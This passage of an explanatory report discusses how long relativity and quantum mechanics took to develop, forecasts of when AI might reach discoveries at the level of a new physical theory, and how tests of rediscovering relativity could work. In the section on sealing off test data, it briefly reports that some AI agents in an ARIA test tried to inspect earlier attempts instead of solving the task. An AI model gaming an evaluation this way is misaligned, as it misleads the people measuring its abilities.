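| First anomaly | 56 years, from Mercury's orbit (1859) | 25 years, from the failure of Wien's law (1900) |
| First key idea | 8 years, from the equivalence principle (1907) | 25 years, from energy quanta (1900) |
| Start of concentrated work | 4 years, from Einstein's return to gravity (1911) | 12 years, from Bohr's atom (1913) |

The first row is the least reliable. Zahavy dates the Mercury anomaly to 1845, but Urbain Le Verrier published it in 1859. Astronomers then blamed an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan, so for decades few saw the anomaly as a problem for Newton's theory. The count for quantum mechanics could also start earlier, with Kirchhoff's radiation problem of 1859, which would make its development time 66 years.

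The other rows also depend on choices. Someone who considers light quanta the first truly quantum idea would count 20 years instead of 25. *Selected solutions of Einstein's field equations* places the start of Einstein's systematic work on gravity in Prague in 1911 and 1912, whereas Janssen and Renn think he began in earnest after leaving the patent office in 1909. Including the uncertainty principle adds two years to every figure for quantum mechanics. A forecaster who expects an AI system to take "as long as Einstein did" could therefore mean anything from four years to more than fifty, before adjusting for how fast the AI works.

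### What took the time

Einstein took eight years to get from the equivalence principle to the field equations. He spent about three and a half years mostly on other problems, a little over a year on unchanging gravitational fields, about ten months learning Riemann's mathematics and using it to build the draft theory, and almost two and a half years developing and defending that theory.

Einstein was able to finish general relativity without waiting for a new experiment. His main observational check, the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, had been known for half a century. The astronomer Erwin Freundlich travelled to Crimea to look for the bending of starlight during the eclipse of August 1914, but the First World War broke out and the Russians interned him. The bending was not measured until 1919.

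Einstein wrote to Hilbert in November 1915 that he had considered the right kind of equations three years earlier. He said it had been harder to recognise them as a natural generalisation of Newton's law than to find them.

The quantum physicists also applied existing mathematics quickly once somebody recognised that it was relevant. In 1915 Planck tried to extend his quantum rule to more complicated systems, but he didn't know the methods that astronomers used for planetary orbits. The astronomer Karl Schwarzschild knew them and solved the problem a few months later. Born soon recognised Heisenberg's arrays as matrices.

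Experiments mattered more for quantum theory. In the Compton effect, which Arthur Compton reported in 1923, X-rays bounce off electrons as if they were particles. *The Rise of Quantum Mechanics* (2008) notes that physicists took years after the first quantum ideas to see the light quantum as a particle. But many of the results that conflicted with the old quantum theory were not new. Dispersion later proved very hard to explain with Bohr's orbits, but physicists had a classical theory of it before he proposed his atom. They spent most of the intervening years finding out how much the orbits could explain.

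The longest delays in developing both theories came from ideas that physicists were slow to give up. Zahavy thinks a current language model could plausibly carry out the deductions if it started with Einstein's assumptions. That would save months of calculation and study, but it wouldn't by itself remove a false assumption about flat space.

### Few data and many data

Einstein had very little data pointing beyond Newton's theory of gravity. As Zahavy recounts, experiments had confirmed that inertial and gravitational mass were equal to about one part in a billion, and Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly. Einstein instead worked from requirements that the new theory conserve energy and momentum, embody the equivalence principle, extend relativity to accelerated motion, and agree with Newton's theory for weak fields and slow bodies.

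Quantum physicists had a steady supply of spectra, including measurements of how electric and magnetic fields split the lines. Many people could therefore work on the same problems, and they often got the same results. William Wilson and Jun Ishiwara found Sommerfeld's rule independently. Schwarzschild and Paul Epstein explained the effect of an electric field on hydrogen at almost the same time. Paul Dirac found the relation between p and q independently of Born and Jordan.

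Two cases can't establish that one person with clear principles is faster than a crowd with data, and the two theories did not require equally large changes. *The Rise of Quantum Mechanics* argues that general relativity, though revolutionary, still belongs to classical physics because it keeps an objective picture of the world, which quantum mechanics had to give up. Data also didn't prevent mistakes in either case. Sommerfeld's success encouraged a false picture of the atom, and Einstein kept his draft theory for two years after it had failed to match Mercury's orbit.

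It is also an exaggeration to say that one person developed general relativity. The physicist Wolfgang Pauli credited the theory to Einstein alone, but Janssen and Renn object that Grossmann, Besso, Freundlich and several lesser-known physicists supplied parts of it. Still, these contributors were mostly helping with a project that Einstein had started and that few others were pursuing.

### Would someone else have found them?

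The case for a replacement is strongest for special relativity. By 1905 Lorentz and the French mathematician Henri Poincaré had much of its mathematics, including the formula that relates the time t of one observer to the time t′ of another moving at speed v along the x direction:

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

*Convergences and Divergences* (2025) discusses a book by Jean-Marc Ginoux, who credits Poincaré with having a principle of relativity, the rule for adding velocities and other key results before June 1905. Einstein's paper was largely a restatement if a theory is mainly its equations, but Zahavy notes that predecessors such as Poincaré treated t′ as a fictitious time, whereas Einstein treated it simply as time. Einstein later wrote that in 1905 he had known Lorentz's work of 1895 but not Lorentz's later papers or Poincaré's response to them. Giacomini (2025), in *Lorentz, Poincaré,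 Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity*, argues that the real revolution was Maxwell's electrodynamics, which made special relativity necessary. On that view, special relativity would probably have arrived only a few years later without Einstein.

Hilbert might have replaced Einstein in the last few months of work on general relativity, but this is little evidence about who could have replaced him in 1907, because Hilbert had started from Einstein's lectures. Hilbert presented his own field equations on 20 November 1915, five days before Einstein, but printer's proofs of his paper, which surfaced in the late 1990s, still restrict the coordinates much as the draft theory did. He removed the restriction before publishing in March 1916. Part of one page of the proofs is missing, and a few critics still dispute this reading of them.

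The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström is a better candidate for that. He developed a theory of gravity within special relativity, and in 1914 Einstein and his colleague Adriaan Fokker showed that it could also be expressed using curved space-time. But Nordström's theory predicted that Mercury's orbit would shift by about 7 seconds of arc per century in the wrong direction. Without Einstein, physicists might well have had a relativistic theory of gravity by 1914 and then taken much longer to find the right one.

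The sociologist Robert Merton studied "multiples", discoveries that several scientists make independently. A list from 1922 already contained about 150 of them. Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that multiples suggest discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are working on the problem. In 1961 he had proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples (quoted in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*). He thought a genius was equivalent to many less talented scientists, who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them.

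This is hard to test, because one can always claim that someone else would later have made a discovery that only one person made. Merton also pointed out that historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many people tried and failed, so nobody knows how many scientists it takes to make a solution likely. He warned that if too few work on a problem, a discovery may be "anything but inevitable".

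By this standard, quantum mechanics looks much less dependent on one person than general relativity. In October 1924 John Van Vleck, working almost alone at the University of Minnesota, published a paper covering similar ground to the work that led Heisenberg to matrix mechanics. Duncan and Janssen, in *On the verge of Umdeutung in Minnesota*, are tempted to ask why he did not take the next step himself. Gravity attracted far less interest. Planck and Walther Nernst, who recruited Einstein to Berlin, mainly wanted his help with quantum physics.

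Merton's idea that a crowd of scientists can match a genius applies to AI, because a company can run thousands of copies of a model on one problem. But the copies have the same training, and if they also share the same false assumptions, they would contribute far less than the same number of independent scientists.

### The gap since the 1970s

Physicists completed the Standard Model in the 1970s and have not accepted a new framework-level theory since. If the Standard Model is a law within an existing framework, as Shalyt and colleagues classify it, the last framework-level theory may be considerably older.

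One explanation is that the remaining ideas are harder, though Shalyt and colleagues think it is too early to conclude this. They suggest that past physicists benefited from a separation of scales, which let them find laws for one range of sizes or energies without understanding all the others. Where the scales don't separate, there may be no simple theory. But their examples come from the physics of materials, chemistry and biology, so this is only indirect evidence about fundamental physics.

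Another explanation is missing data. Experiments have become extremely expensive, and *Classics in Historiography of Science* points out that nobody knows exactly how powerful a particle collider the next advances will require. The history gives this explanation mixed support. Einstein developed general relativity with hardly any new data, though he could check his equations against Mercury's orbit. It is hard to imagine anyone developing quantum mechanics without spectra.

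The organisation of science may also be at fault. Djajadikerta argues that reviewers trained in the existing paradigm tend to resist work that would replace it, and that laboratories such as Bell Labs succeeded because small groups had enough protection to pursue unpromising ideas. Merton warned in 1963 that funders who try to avoid "wasteful duplication" could reduce the chance that anyone solves a fundamental problem. These arguments are plausible, but Djajadikerta admits that there have been few paradigm shifts and that nobody can run controlled experiments on institutions. Einstein's career doesn't settle the matter, because he produced special relativity as a patent clerk but finished general relativity in a well-paid post without teaching duties.

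We can't tell from the gap alone which explanation is right. It may not even mean that something has gone wrong, since more than two centuries passed between Newton's *Principia* (1687) and special relativity. The explanation matters for AI because large numbers of tireless AI researchers could help if the ideas are merely hard to find or if institutions discourage people from looking for them, but they would have to wait for new instruments if the main problem is missing data.

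## When do experts and forecasters expect it?

The leading dated forecasts about AI are about AGI, a Nobel-level discovery, or the automation of AI research, rather than a framework-level theory. They are still relevant because a system that reached one of these milestones might also be able to produce such a theory or help physicists find one. How relevant each forecast is depends on exactly what event the forecaster had in mind.

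### What people have predicted

Hassabis comes closest to dating the ability itself. For a long time he put AGI at least five to ten years away. He shortened this to three to five years in early 2026 and to two to three years in October, according to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026). His predicted date has therefore moved earlier. Five to ten years from 2025 is 2030 to 2035, while his latest forecast gives late 2028 to late 2029. In June 2025 he was still saying that AGI would allow people to colonise the galaxy "beginning in 2030", according to *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (Wilkins, 2025).

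Hassabis wouldn't call a system AGI unless it could think originally, and he proposed the Einstein test to check this. In 程's account, the system would receive only the science of before 1901 and would have to reach Einstein's results of 1905, including special relativity. Together with his date for AGI, his definition implies that an AI system will be able to rediscover special relativity by about the end of 2029. That is still some way from a forecast of a new theory, because the evidence available in 1901 was enough for a person to find special relativity within a few years, but nobody knows whether today's evidence is enough to find the next framework. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis thinks AGI could transform scientific research first, and physics in particular, but that prediction has no resolution criterion.

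The longest timelines come from a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives their answers from April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. (A footnote describes a higher standard, the top human performance.) The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

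The condition matters because multiplying the experts' medians gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Interpolating between their figures suggests that the overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s. Even an exact date for this kind of AGI would be weak evidence of when AI could produce a great theory. AGI could arrive without such a theory, because a 90th-percentile physicist doesn't produce one. An AI system might also produce a theory of gravity long before AGI arrives, because the definition requires AI to do every office job at a competitive price.

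*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a report from Anthropic, found that 39% of US adults and 91% of the Anthropic staff who responded expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. These figures are shares of people, not probabilities. If every staff respondent thought the chance was 60% and therefore answered yes, the share would be 100%. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the report, explains that the question was about what would be technically possible, whether or not anyone used AI that way.

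The pollsters surveyed 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees in August 2026. The adults came from an opt-in online panel. On each question, between 12% and 21% of them answered "don't know", and Sacher and colleagues excluded those answers. In September, the polling firm Morning Consult asked another 7,613 adults the same questions, and the 39% rose to 44%, the largest change of any item. Nine days before this second poll began, OpenAI had announced the solution of a famous mathematical problem, which may partly explain the increase.

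In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that AI working with humans would make a Nobel-winning discovery within a year, according to AInauten News' *AI will help make a Nobel prize-winning discovery within a year* (2026). That sets a deadline of May 2027 for the discovery, though the prize itself would probably come much later. A discovery in medicine would count, and so would one in which people had the main idea.

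### Judgement and trends

People reach dates like these by judgement, by extrapolating trends, or from base rates, and most forecasters mix the three.

Judgement means weighing whatever evidence seems relevant without a fixed formula. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes how Dan Mayland, who also works on the panel, did this for a question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each. The panel had to give the probability that AI would solve one, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. Mayland read the prize rules, considered how long the problems had been open, and imagined that his forecast had proved too high and then too low, to see what he might have missed.

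The biggest influence on Mayland's answer was Hassabis's statement in early 2025 that DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide how seriously to take it. This is sensible, since nobody can be an expert on everything, but it means that a panel's forecast and a chief executive's forecast are not fully independent. If they agree, the panel may simply have followed the chief executive's forecast.

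METR, which tests AI systems, estimates how long the software tasks that AI can complete would take a human expert. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, originally extrapolated the trend in this task length to predict when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its software engineers than give up AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this method serviceable but say it has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear what task length corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite length does. People also disagree about how much the trend will accelerate, which can change the predicted date enormously.

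The group now prefers to base its forecasts on how much AI speeds up software engineers. If AI makes them u times as fast, the forecaster estimates how long u − 1 takes to double and extends this growth to the level full automation requires. For example, going from u = 1.5 to u = 9 takes four doublings, because u − 1 rises from 0.5 to 8.

Forecasts of this kind can change quickly. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without any AI. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. After this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the superhuman researcher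 would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown.

That researcher would work on AI, not physics. The method is hard to extend to framework-level theories because a growth trend needs a nonzero starting value, and AI systems have produced no such theories so far. Trend forecasts can estimate when an earlier step, the automation of AI research, will happen, but someone still has to judge how long a great theory would take after that.

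New ideas may not follow trends. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), the former theoretical physicist Matt von Hippel describes challenging AI companies to do a very long calculation from his old subfield. Anthropic's Claude did it within about a month. Von Hippel had wanted a problem that researchers knew how to solve in principle, because he considered computational difficulty more certain. He says nobody quite knows how hard a new idea is to find until someone finds it.

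### A base rate for great theories

A base-rate forecast starts from how often something has happened before. Physicists have no agreed list of framework-level theories, but a reasonable one contains seven since 1687: Newton's mechanics, thermodynamics, statistical mechanics, Maxwell's electromagnetism, special relativity, general relativity and quantum mechanics. Seven in 339 years is about 0.02 a year. If theories arrive at random at a steady rate r, the chance of at least one in t years is

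P = 1 − e^(−rt)

With r = 0.02 and t = 10, the chance is 18%. If AI makes the whole process five times as fast, r becomes 0.1 and the chance rises to 63%.

But AI can't speed up everything equally. Suppose that a fraction w of the time goes on waiting for data, which AI does nothing to shorten, and that AI makes the rest of the work s times as fast. The overall speed-up is then

S = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

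If half the time is spent waiting and half thinking, making the thinking five times as fast makes the whole process only 1.67 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would at most double the overall speed, so the ten-year chance stays below 33%.

The table shows how much the answer depends on these choices.

| Assumption | Theories per year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Seven theories since 1687 | 0.02 | 18% |
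| Only three deserve the name | 0.009 | 8% |
| Twelve deserve the name | 0.035 | 30% |
| Seven, with everything five times as fast | 0.1 | 63% |
| Seven, with half the work five times as fast and half waiting | 0.033 | 28% |
| Seven, with half the work instantaneous and half waiting | 0.04 | just under 33% |
| Only the last 50 years, with no new theory | about 0.01 | 9% |

The last row has no new theories in 50 years, which would give a rate of zero and no chance of one ever. That is clearly too strong a conclusion, so statisticians correct for it by adding a fraction of an event. Adding half an event, and allowing for uncertainty about the true rate, gives 1 − (50/60)^½, or about 9%. Adding a whole event is also defensible and gives 1 − 50/60, or about 17%, which is almost the same as the figure based on all the years since Newton.

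The recent 50-year gap is weaker evidence of a slowdown than it looks. If the true rate is still 0.02 new theories a year, there is a 37% chance, or e^(−1), of going 50 years without one. But if quantum mechanics was the last new framework, the gap is about a century, which has only about a 14% chance at the same rate.

A steady rate is a doubtful assumption. Three of the seven theories appeared in roughly the two decades after 1905. There are also far more physicists than in Newton's time, so a steady rate per year would mean that each physicist is now much less likely to find a new framework.

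The fivefold speed-up is only an illustration. METR's estimate for AI research at Anthropic was about twofold, and Lifland and colleagues note that METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. AI research should be one of the easier fields to accelerate, since its experiments run on computers. AI also helps more with some parts of science than with others. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), an analysis of 207,000 research sessions with Claude, examines why researchers use it more for some tasks than for others. If AI helps least with the slowest step, the overall speed-up will be small even if the other steps become much faster.

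The waiting share matters most once AI is very fast. Einstein hardly waited for new data while working on general relativity, and a share that close to zero would allow the full 63% chance. But if the next theory depends on an instrument that takes decades to build, the share might be 90%. The speed-up could then never exceed a factor of 1.11, and the ten-year chance would stay below 20%.

All these figures are chances that somebody proposes such a theory, with or without AI. A forecast about AI also requires an assumption about how likely an AI system is to be the main author. If that likelihood is 50%, for example, a 63% chance of a new theory becomes about a 32% chance of one produced mainly by AI. Physicists might also take many more years to accept the theory.

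By the same formula, an even chance of a new theory within three years requires a rate of about 0.23 a year, nearly twelve times the historical rate. This is possible if AI can do almost all of the work. But if half the time is unavoidable waiting, the three-year chance can't exceed about 11%, no matter how capable the AI is.

### How forecasters did on mathematics

Forecasts about famous mathematical problems are a useful check because many people made them and AI has since solved some of the problems. A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem. Their median answer was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

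The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was more optimistic a year later. Its experts and superforecasters both gave a median chance of about 20% for a solution with substantial help from AI by 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) puts the forecast for 2040 at 60%. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the experts disagreed widely about 2040, with the top quarter giving 81% and the bottom quarter 30%.

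As late as June 2026, *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) reported new results that cast doubt on AI's promise for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Millennium problem about these equations. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the solution shows that the equations can sometimes "blow up", meaning that a quantity such as the fluid's speed becomes infinite. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but didn't contribute as subject experts. The computer-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis,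 another Millennium problem, followed in November, 28 years earlier than the researchers' median forecast.

A few people did expect this. Hassabis's forecast of a year and a half from early 2025 pointed to the second half of 2026, so his timing was about right, although OpenAI did it rather than DeepMind. Todd recounts that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, also predicted in July 2025 that mathematics would progress rapidly, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

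But the official result of the panel's question could still favour the sceptics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a problem counted as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute said so. Clay's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians, so a solution published in late 2026 can't qualify before late 2028. Mayland gave only 2% for 2027, mainly because of the two-year rule, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. For the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem already solved, the gap between publication and Clay's announcement was seven years, and a similar gap now would last until 2033. So a forecaster who gave 20% for 2030 may have underestimated AI, or may have expected the rules to delay recognition of a solution.

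This defence doesn't work for the 2024 survey if the researchers were simply estimating when AI would solve such a problem. It also doesn't explain the errors on tests with quick answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an earlier study found experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In August 2025 Todd, a member of the panel who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

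Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did better but were still too slow, and that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Someone who took the leaders' six-month predictions and allowed six to 18 months for them would have done well. This is a reason to give Hassabis's forecast more weight than a sceptic might. But the forecasting errors aren't independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would keep improving at the faster rate of the previous year, and many of his forecasts assumed something in between. One such mistake can make dozens of forecasts too slow, so together they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be.

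The record also shows that base rates can mislead. Between 2000 and 2025, mathematicians solved one Millennium problem, or 0.04 a year, which implies a 4% chance of another solution in 2026. Mayland thought even this rate was too high, because the problems had been open for about a century on average. AI then solved at least two in three months. The human rate was a poor guide to what AI would do, and the 18% figure for physics could be wrong for the same reason.

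Progress in physics should be slower, however, because in these cases mathematicians had stated the problems precisely, a computer could check the Riemann proof, and nobody had to wait for an experiment. People also still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, but in mathematics the gap turned out to be small. His mistake is a good reason to expect AI to master the mathematics of a new physical theory sooner than most forecasters would have said in 2025. It is much weaker evidence about how soon AI will choose the right new concepts, and it is no reason to expect the necessary data any earlier.

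## How would a test of rediscovering relativity work?

Some researchers propose testing whether AI can choose the right new concepts in physics by asking it to rediscover a known theory. Testers would give an AI system only what physicists knew before the theory was found, then see whether it finds the theory too. They could check its answer against the known theory, so a result could come within months rather than decades, but the fact that they already know the answer is also a drawback.

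### Hassabis's two versions

In a September 2025 interview, Hassabis described the version of the test with a 1901 cut-off and special relativity as the target. The Singju Post's transcript, *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025), gives his reasons. He thinks great scientists differ from good ones because they make intuitive leaps, perhaps by spotting an analogy with another subject. He said AI systems could prove a conjecture someone gave them but couldn't yet come up with a new one.

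On 17 February 2026, at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc), he changed the test's date and target, proposing to train a system with a cut-off of 1911 and see whether it could produce general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), he calls this "a true test of whether we have a full AGI system". He said that existing systems couldn't pass it and that AGI was still a few years away.

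Hassabis didn't say who would assemble the texts, what question the system would get, how many attempts it could make or who would mark the answer. It is also unclear how much the system would have to do. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) interprets the test as requiring the system to go all the way from observations to a systematic theory, then make predictions and review them. Under a looser reading, the field equations alone would be enough.

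### A step-by-step protocol

Benrimoh and colleagues filled in many of these gaps. In May 2026, with David Harel and Peter Stone as new co-authors, they published this procedure in Communications of the ACM:

1. The developers submit their system's architecture, specification and training procedure to the testing team.
2. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough that the developers don't know in advance.
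3. The system receives a dataset of all the knowledge available before the breakthrough, and nothing later. It may train on the data and return to them during the test, and the testers check that it has no other source of knowledge.
4. The testers point the system to problems that scientists of the time hadn't solved, without highlighting facts that only hindsight makes important.
5. A team of experts acts as a research assistant. If the system asks for an experimental result, the team supplies it, provided that scientists of the period had it or could have obtained it. Otherwise the system may design its own way to do the experiment, and the team must get it carried out.
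6. The run ends when the system reports success, asserts a wrong answer or gives up.
7. The experts verify the answer and compare it with the historical one. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the original or supersedes it.

It is hard to seal the system off from information it shouldn't have. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model they trained on text from before 1931. 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* that this model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Agents may also look for leaks. In early runs of a test by the British research agency ARIA (2026), set in artificial worlds, some agents tried to inspect earlier attempts instead of working out the rules themselves.

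The research assistant could give a system more than Einstein had. Suppose a system with the 1911 record asks how far starlight bends as it grazes the Sun. Freundlich set out to measure this in 1914, so the experiment was feasible, and the team would have to answer: about 1.75 seconds of arc. Einstein's 1911 paper had predicted only half as much. For a star of mass M and radius R, with G as Newton's gravitational constant, the two predictions are

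1911: 2GM/(c²R)  1915: 4GM/(c²R)

The missing half comes from the curvature of space, so a single number from the assistant could show that space isn't flat. Einstein's assumption that it was flat held him up for three years. In a longer version from 2025, Benrimoh and colleagues would let the team refuse an experiment that cost far more than the original discovery required, but that rule wouldn't clearly exclude an eclipse expedition.

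The stopping rule, by contrast, is too strict. Einstein would have failed under it, because the run would have ended with his draft theory of 1913, which he believed but which was wrong. Letting a system publish, hear criticism and revise would be fairer, but any criticism from someone who knows the correct theory would also give the system a hint.

The comparison at the end may also be too lenient. Benrimoh and colleagues focus on physics and mathematics because experts in those fields can prove that two differently worded theories are equivalent. But the final form of Lorentz's ether theory has the same transformation formulas as special relativity and predicts the same measurements, so a system that rediscovered it could arguably pass without giving up the ether. The committee would also have to ask whether the system's theory treats t′ simply as time or as a calculating device. Shalyt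 and colleagues would judge whether the system invents principles similar to Einstein's. That criterion is more relevant, but it relies more on the judges' discretion.

Benrimoh and colleagues deliberately leave many details to historians, AI experts and leading scientists in the relevant field. These include what limits to set on time and resources, which experts and breakthroughs to choose, how to curate the data, how to decide whether an answer matches, and how many challenges a system must pass. In 2025 they wrote that one success would be remarkable and five or ten would be extraordinary.

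They also propose giving a system, ideally one that has passed the historical test, all current knowledge and asking it to produce a breakthrough in a chosen field. This would take much more time and money. There would also be no known answer to check the result against, so it would be more an attempt to do physics with AI than a test.

### What the cut-off leaves to find

A system with a cut-off at the end of 1911 could read about many of the ideas Einstein needed. Zahavy lists seven requirements that Einstein brought together for his theory in 1912 and 1913, some of which were already in print.

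| Requirement | State at the end of 1911 |
|---|---|
| Extend relativity to accelerated motion | In print, as a goal Einstein raised in 1907 |
| Treat gravity and acceleration as equivalent | In print since 1907 |
| Agree with Newton for weak fields and slow bodies | Newton's law was the accepted theory |
| Make the energy, momentum and stress of matter the source of gravity | Max von Laue had described the quantity, but not as the source of gravity |
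| Let gravity's own energy produce more gravity | Missing, but close to results in print |
| Let falling bodies follow the straightest paths in curved space-time | Missing |
| Find a field equation that links curvature to matter | Missing |

Minkowski's four-dimensional geometry was in print too, and so was the mathematics of curved spaces. The system would still have to realise that gravity is curved geometry, that describing it takes ten quantities rather than one, and that this existing mathematics is the right tool. Then it would have to find the equations without repeating Einstein's mistake of getting stuck on flat space. This took Einstein four years, but the test would begin after he had found the equivalence principle, which he called the happiest thought of his life. A cut-off of 1906 would require the system to find that principle as well, and a cut-off of 1904 would require it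 to find both theories of relativity.

The choice of cutoff year matters at least as much for special relativity. Jeannot would provide all scientific data up to 1905, while Hassabis would stop at 1901. By 1901, Michelson and Morley had published their result, Lorentz had proposed that moving objects shorten, and Poincaré had asked what it means to call two distant events simultaneous. Lorentz published his transformations in 1904, and Poincaré's paper followed in June 1905. A system given those papers would mostly need to reinterpret known equations, whereas one with a 1901 cutoff would also need to find them. Even then, a system given everything published by 1901 would have a version of the equations from Joseph Larmor's *Aether and Matter* (1900).

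### Hints from hindsight

Choosing the question helps the system, however carefully the testers word it. In 1911 physicists had urgent puzzles about atoms and radiation, but gravity did not seem urgent. Zahavy points out that Newton's theory left almost no error for a learning system to reduce. A committee that directs a system to gravity has made one of Einstein's most important decisions for it, already knowing that the work will be fruitful. Hassabis said at IISc that scientific taste, which includes asking the right question, is probably the hardest thing for machines to mimic, and a test that supplies the question leaves out most of that taste.

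Benrimoh and colleagues reply that a system needs a question to guide its focus. They suggest that historians could identify what puzzled the discoverers before they found the theory, and that testers should avoid implying that an answer exists. These rules are sensible, but the example they give breaks them. For special relativity, they suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Time dilation is a consequence of the theory that nobody had observed in 1905, and experimenters first measured it directly in 1938. The question would therefore have given a physicist in 1904 much of the answer.

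The testers could hide the target better by giving the system dozens of open questions from the period at once, including some with dull answers, since not every anomaly calls for a new theory. The odd motion of Uranus, for instance, turned out to be caused by Neptune, which had not yet been discovered. A system that proposed a new law of gravity for every odd orbit would be right about Mercury only by luck.

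Testers could also measure the hints a system needs instead of trying to remove them. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans suggests taking a model whose knowledge stops just before a new idea and seeing whether it can fill in the missing parts when given hints. For general relativity, testers could start with the record alone, then reveal that gravity is geometry, then that space need not be flat, and so on. The score would be the amount of help the system needed. This would be more useful to forecasters than a single pass or fail, because they could see whether each year's systems needed fewer hints than the previous year's.

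### Too little text

Even if no later text leaked into the training data, the test might mainly measure how well a system learns from a small amount of text. AI Productivity reports that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on about 22 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) from before 1900. A present-day model trained on ten trillion tokens has about 450 times as much text to learn from. If a model with a 1911 cut-off fails, the reason may be that it had too little text to learn to reason well.

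Benrimoh and colleagues answer that people learn from far less text. Someone who read 300 words a minute, ten hours a day, for twenty years would read about 1.3 billion words, less than a tenth of Hla's collection. They argue that human intelligence must therefore depend a lot on how the brain is built, and they expect at least some systems on the way to superintelligence to pass the test with old data. People also learn through their senses, which haven't changed since Einstein's time, so the protocol would let a system have simulated sensory experience.

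This is a good argument that the test can be passed in principle. It helps a forecaster less, because a company that wants a new theory of physics will use all the text it can get and won't care whether its system needs to read more than Einstein did. Benrimoh and colleagues accept that a system that fails the test might still produce great insights from today's data.

A later target would ease the shortage of training text. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis asks whether an AI system could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Wolf's proposal to use a discovery too recent for the model to know would leave even more text. In biology, an AI system has already proposed a hypothesis about gene transfer in bacteria that matched results the researchers had not yet published, which Benrimoh and colleagues call a valuable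 proof of concept. But physics has no framework-level theory recent enough for these tests, so they avoid the shortage only by using a different kind of discovery.

*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, uses a modern model but disguises the problem, restating landmark discoveries as conceptual puzzles without the field's terminology. This approach would be hard to make convincing for relativity, because a modern model has read many retellings of Einstein's thought experiments and might recognise one in any wording.

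### Luck, tuning and understanding

A system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding general relativity on each attempt has a 63% chance of finding it at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. That success is less impressive if the testers find it by searching the answers for one that matches Einstein's, since nobody could do that for an unknown theory. Luck matters much less if the system has to choose one answer to submit.

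A defender could fairly say that human physics also involved many attempts, most of which historians never counted. Repeated runs would at least show how reliable a system is. ARIA, for example, made 50 attempts with each model and configuration in one of its benchmarks. Benrimoh and colleagues would also test systems on more than one breakthrough, but physics has had few, and there is even less text from before the older ones.

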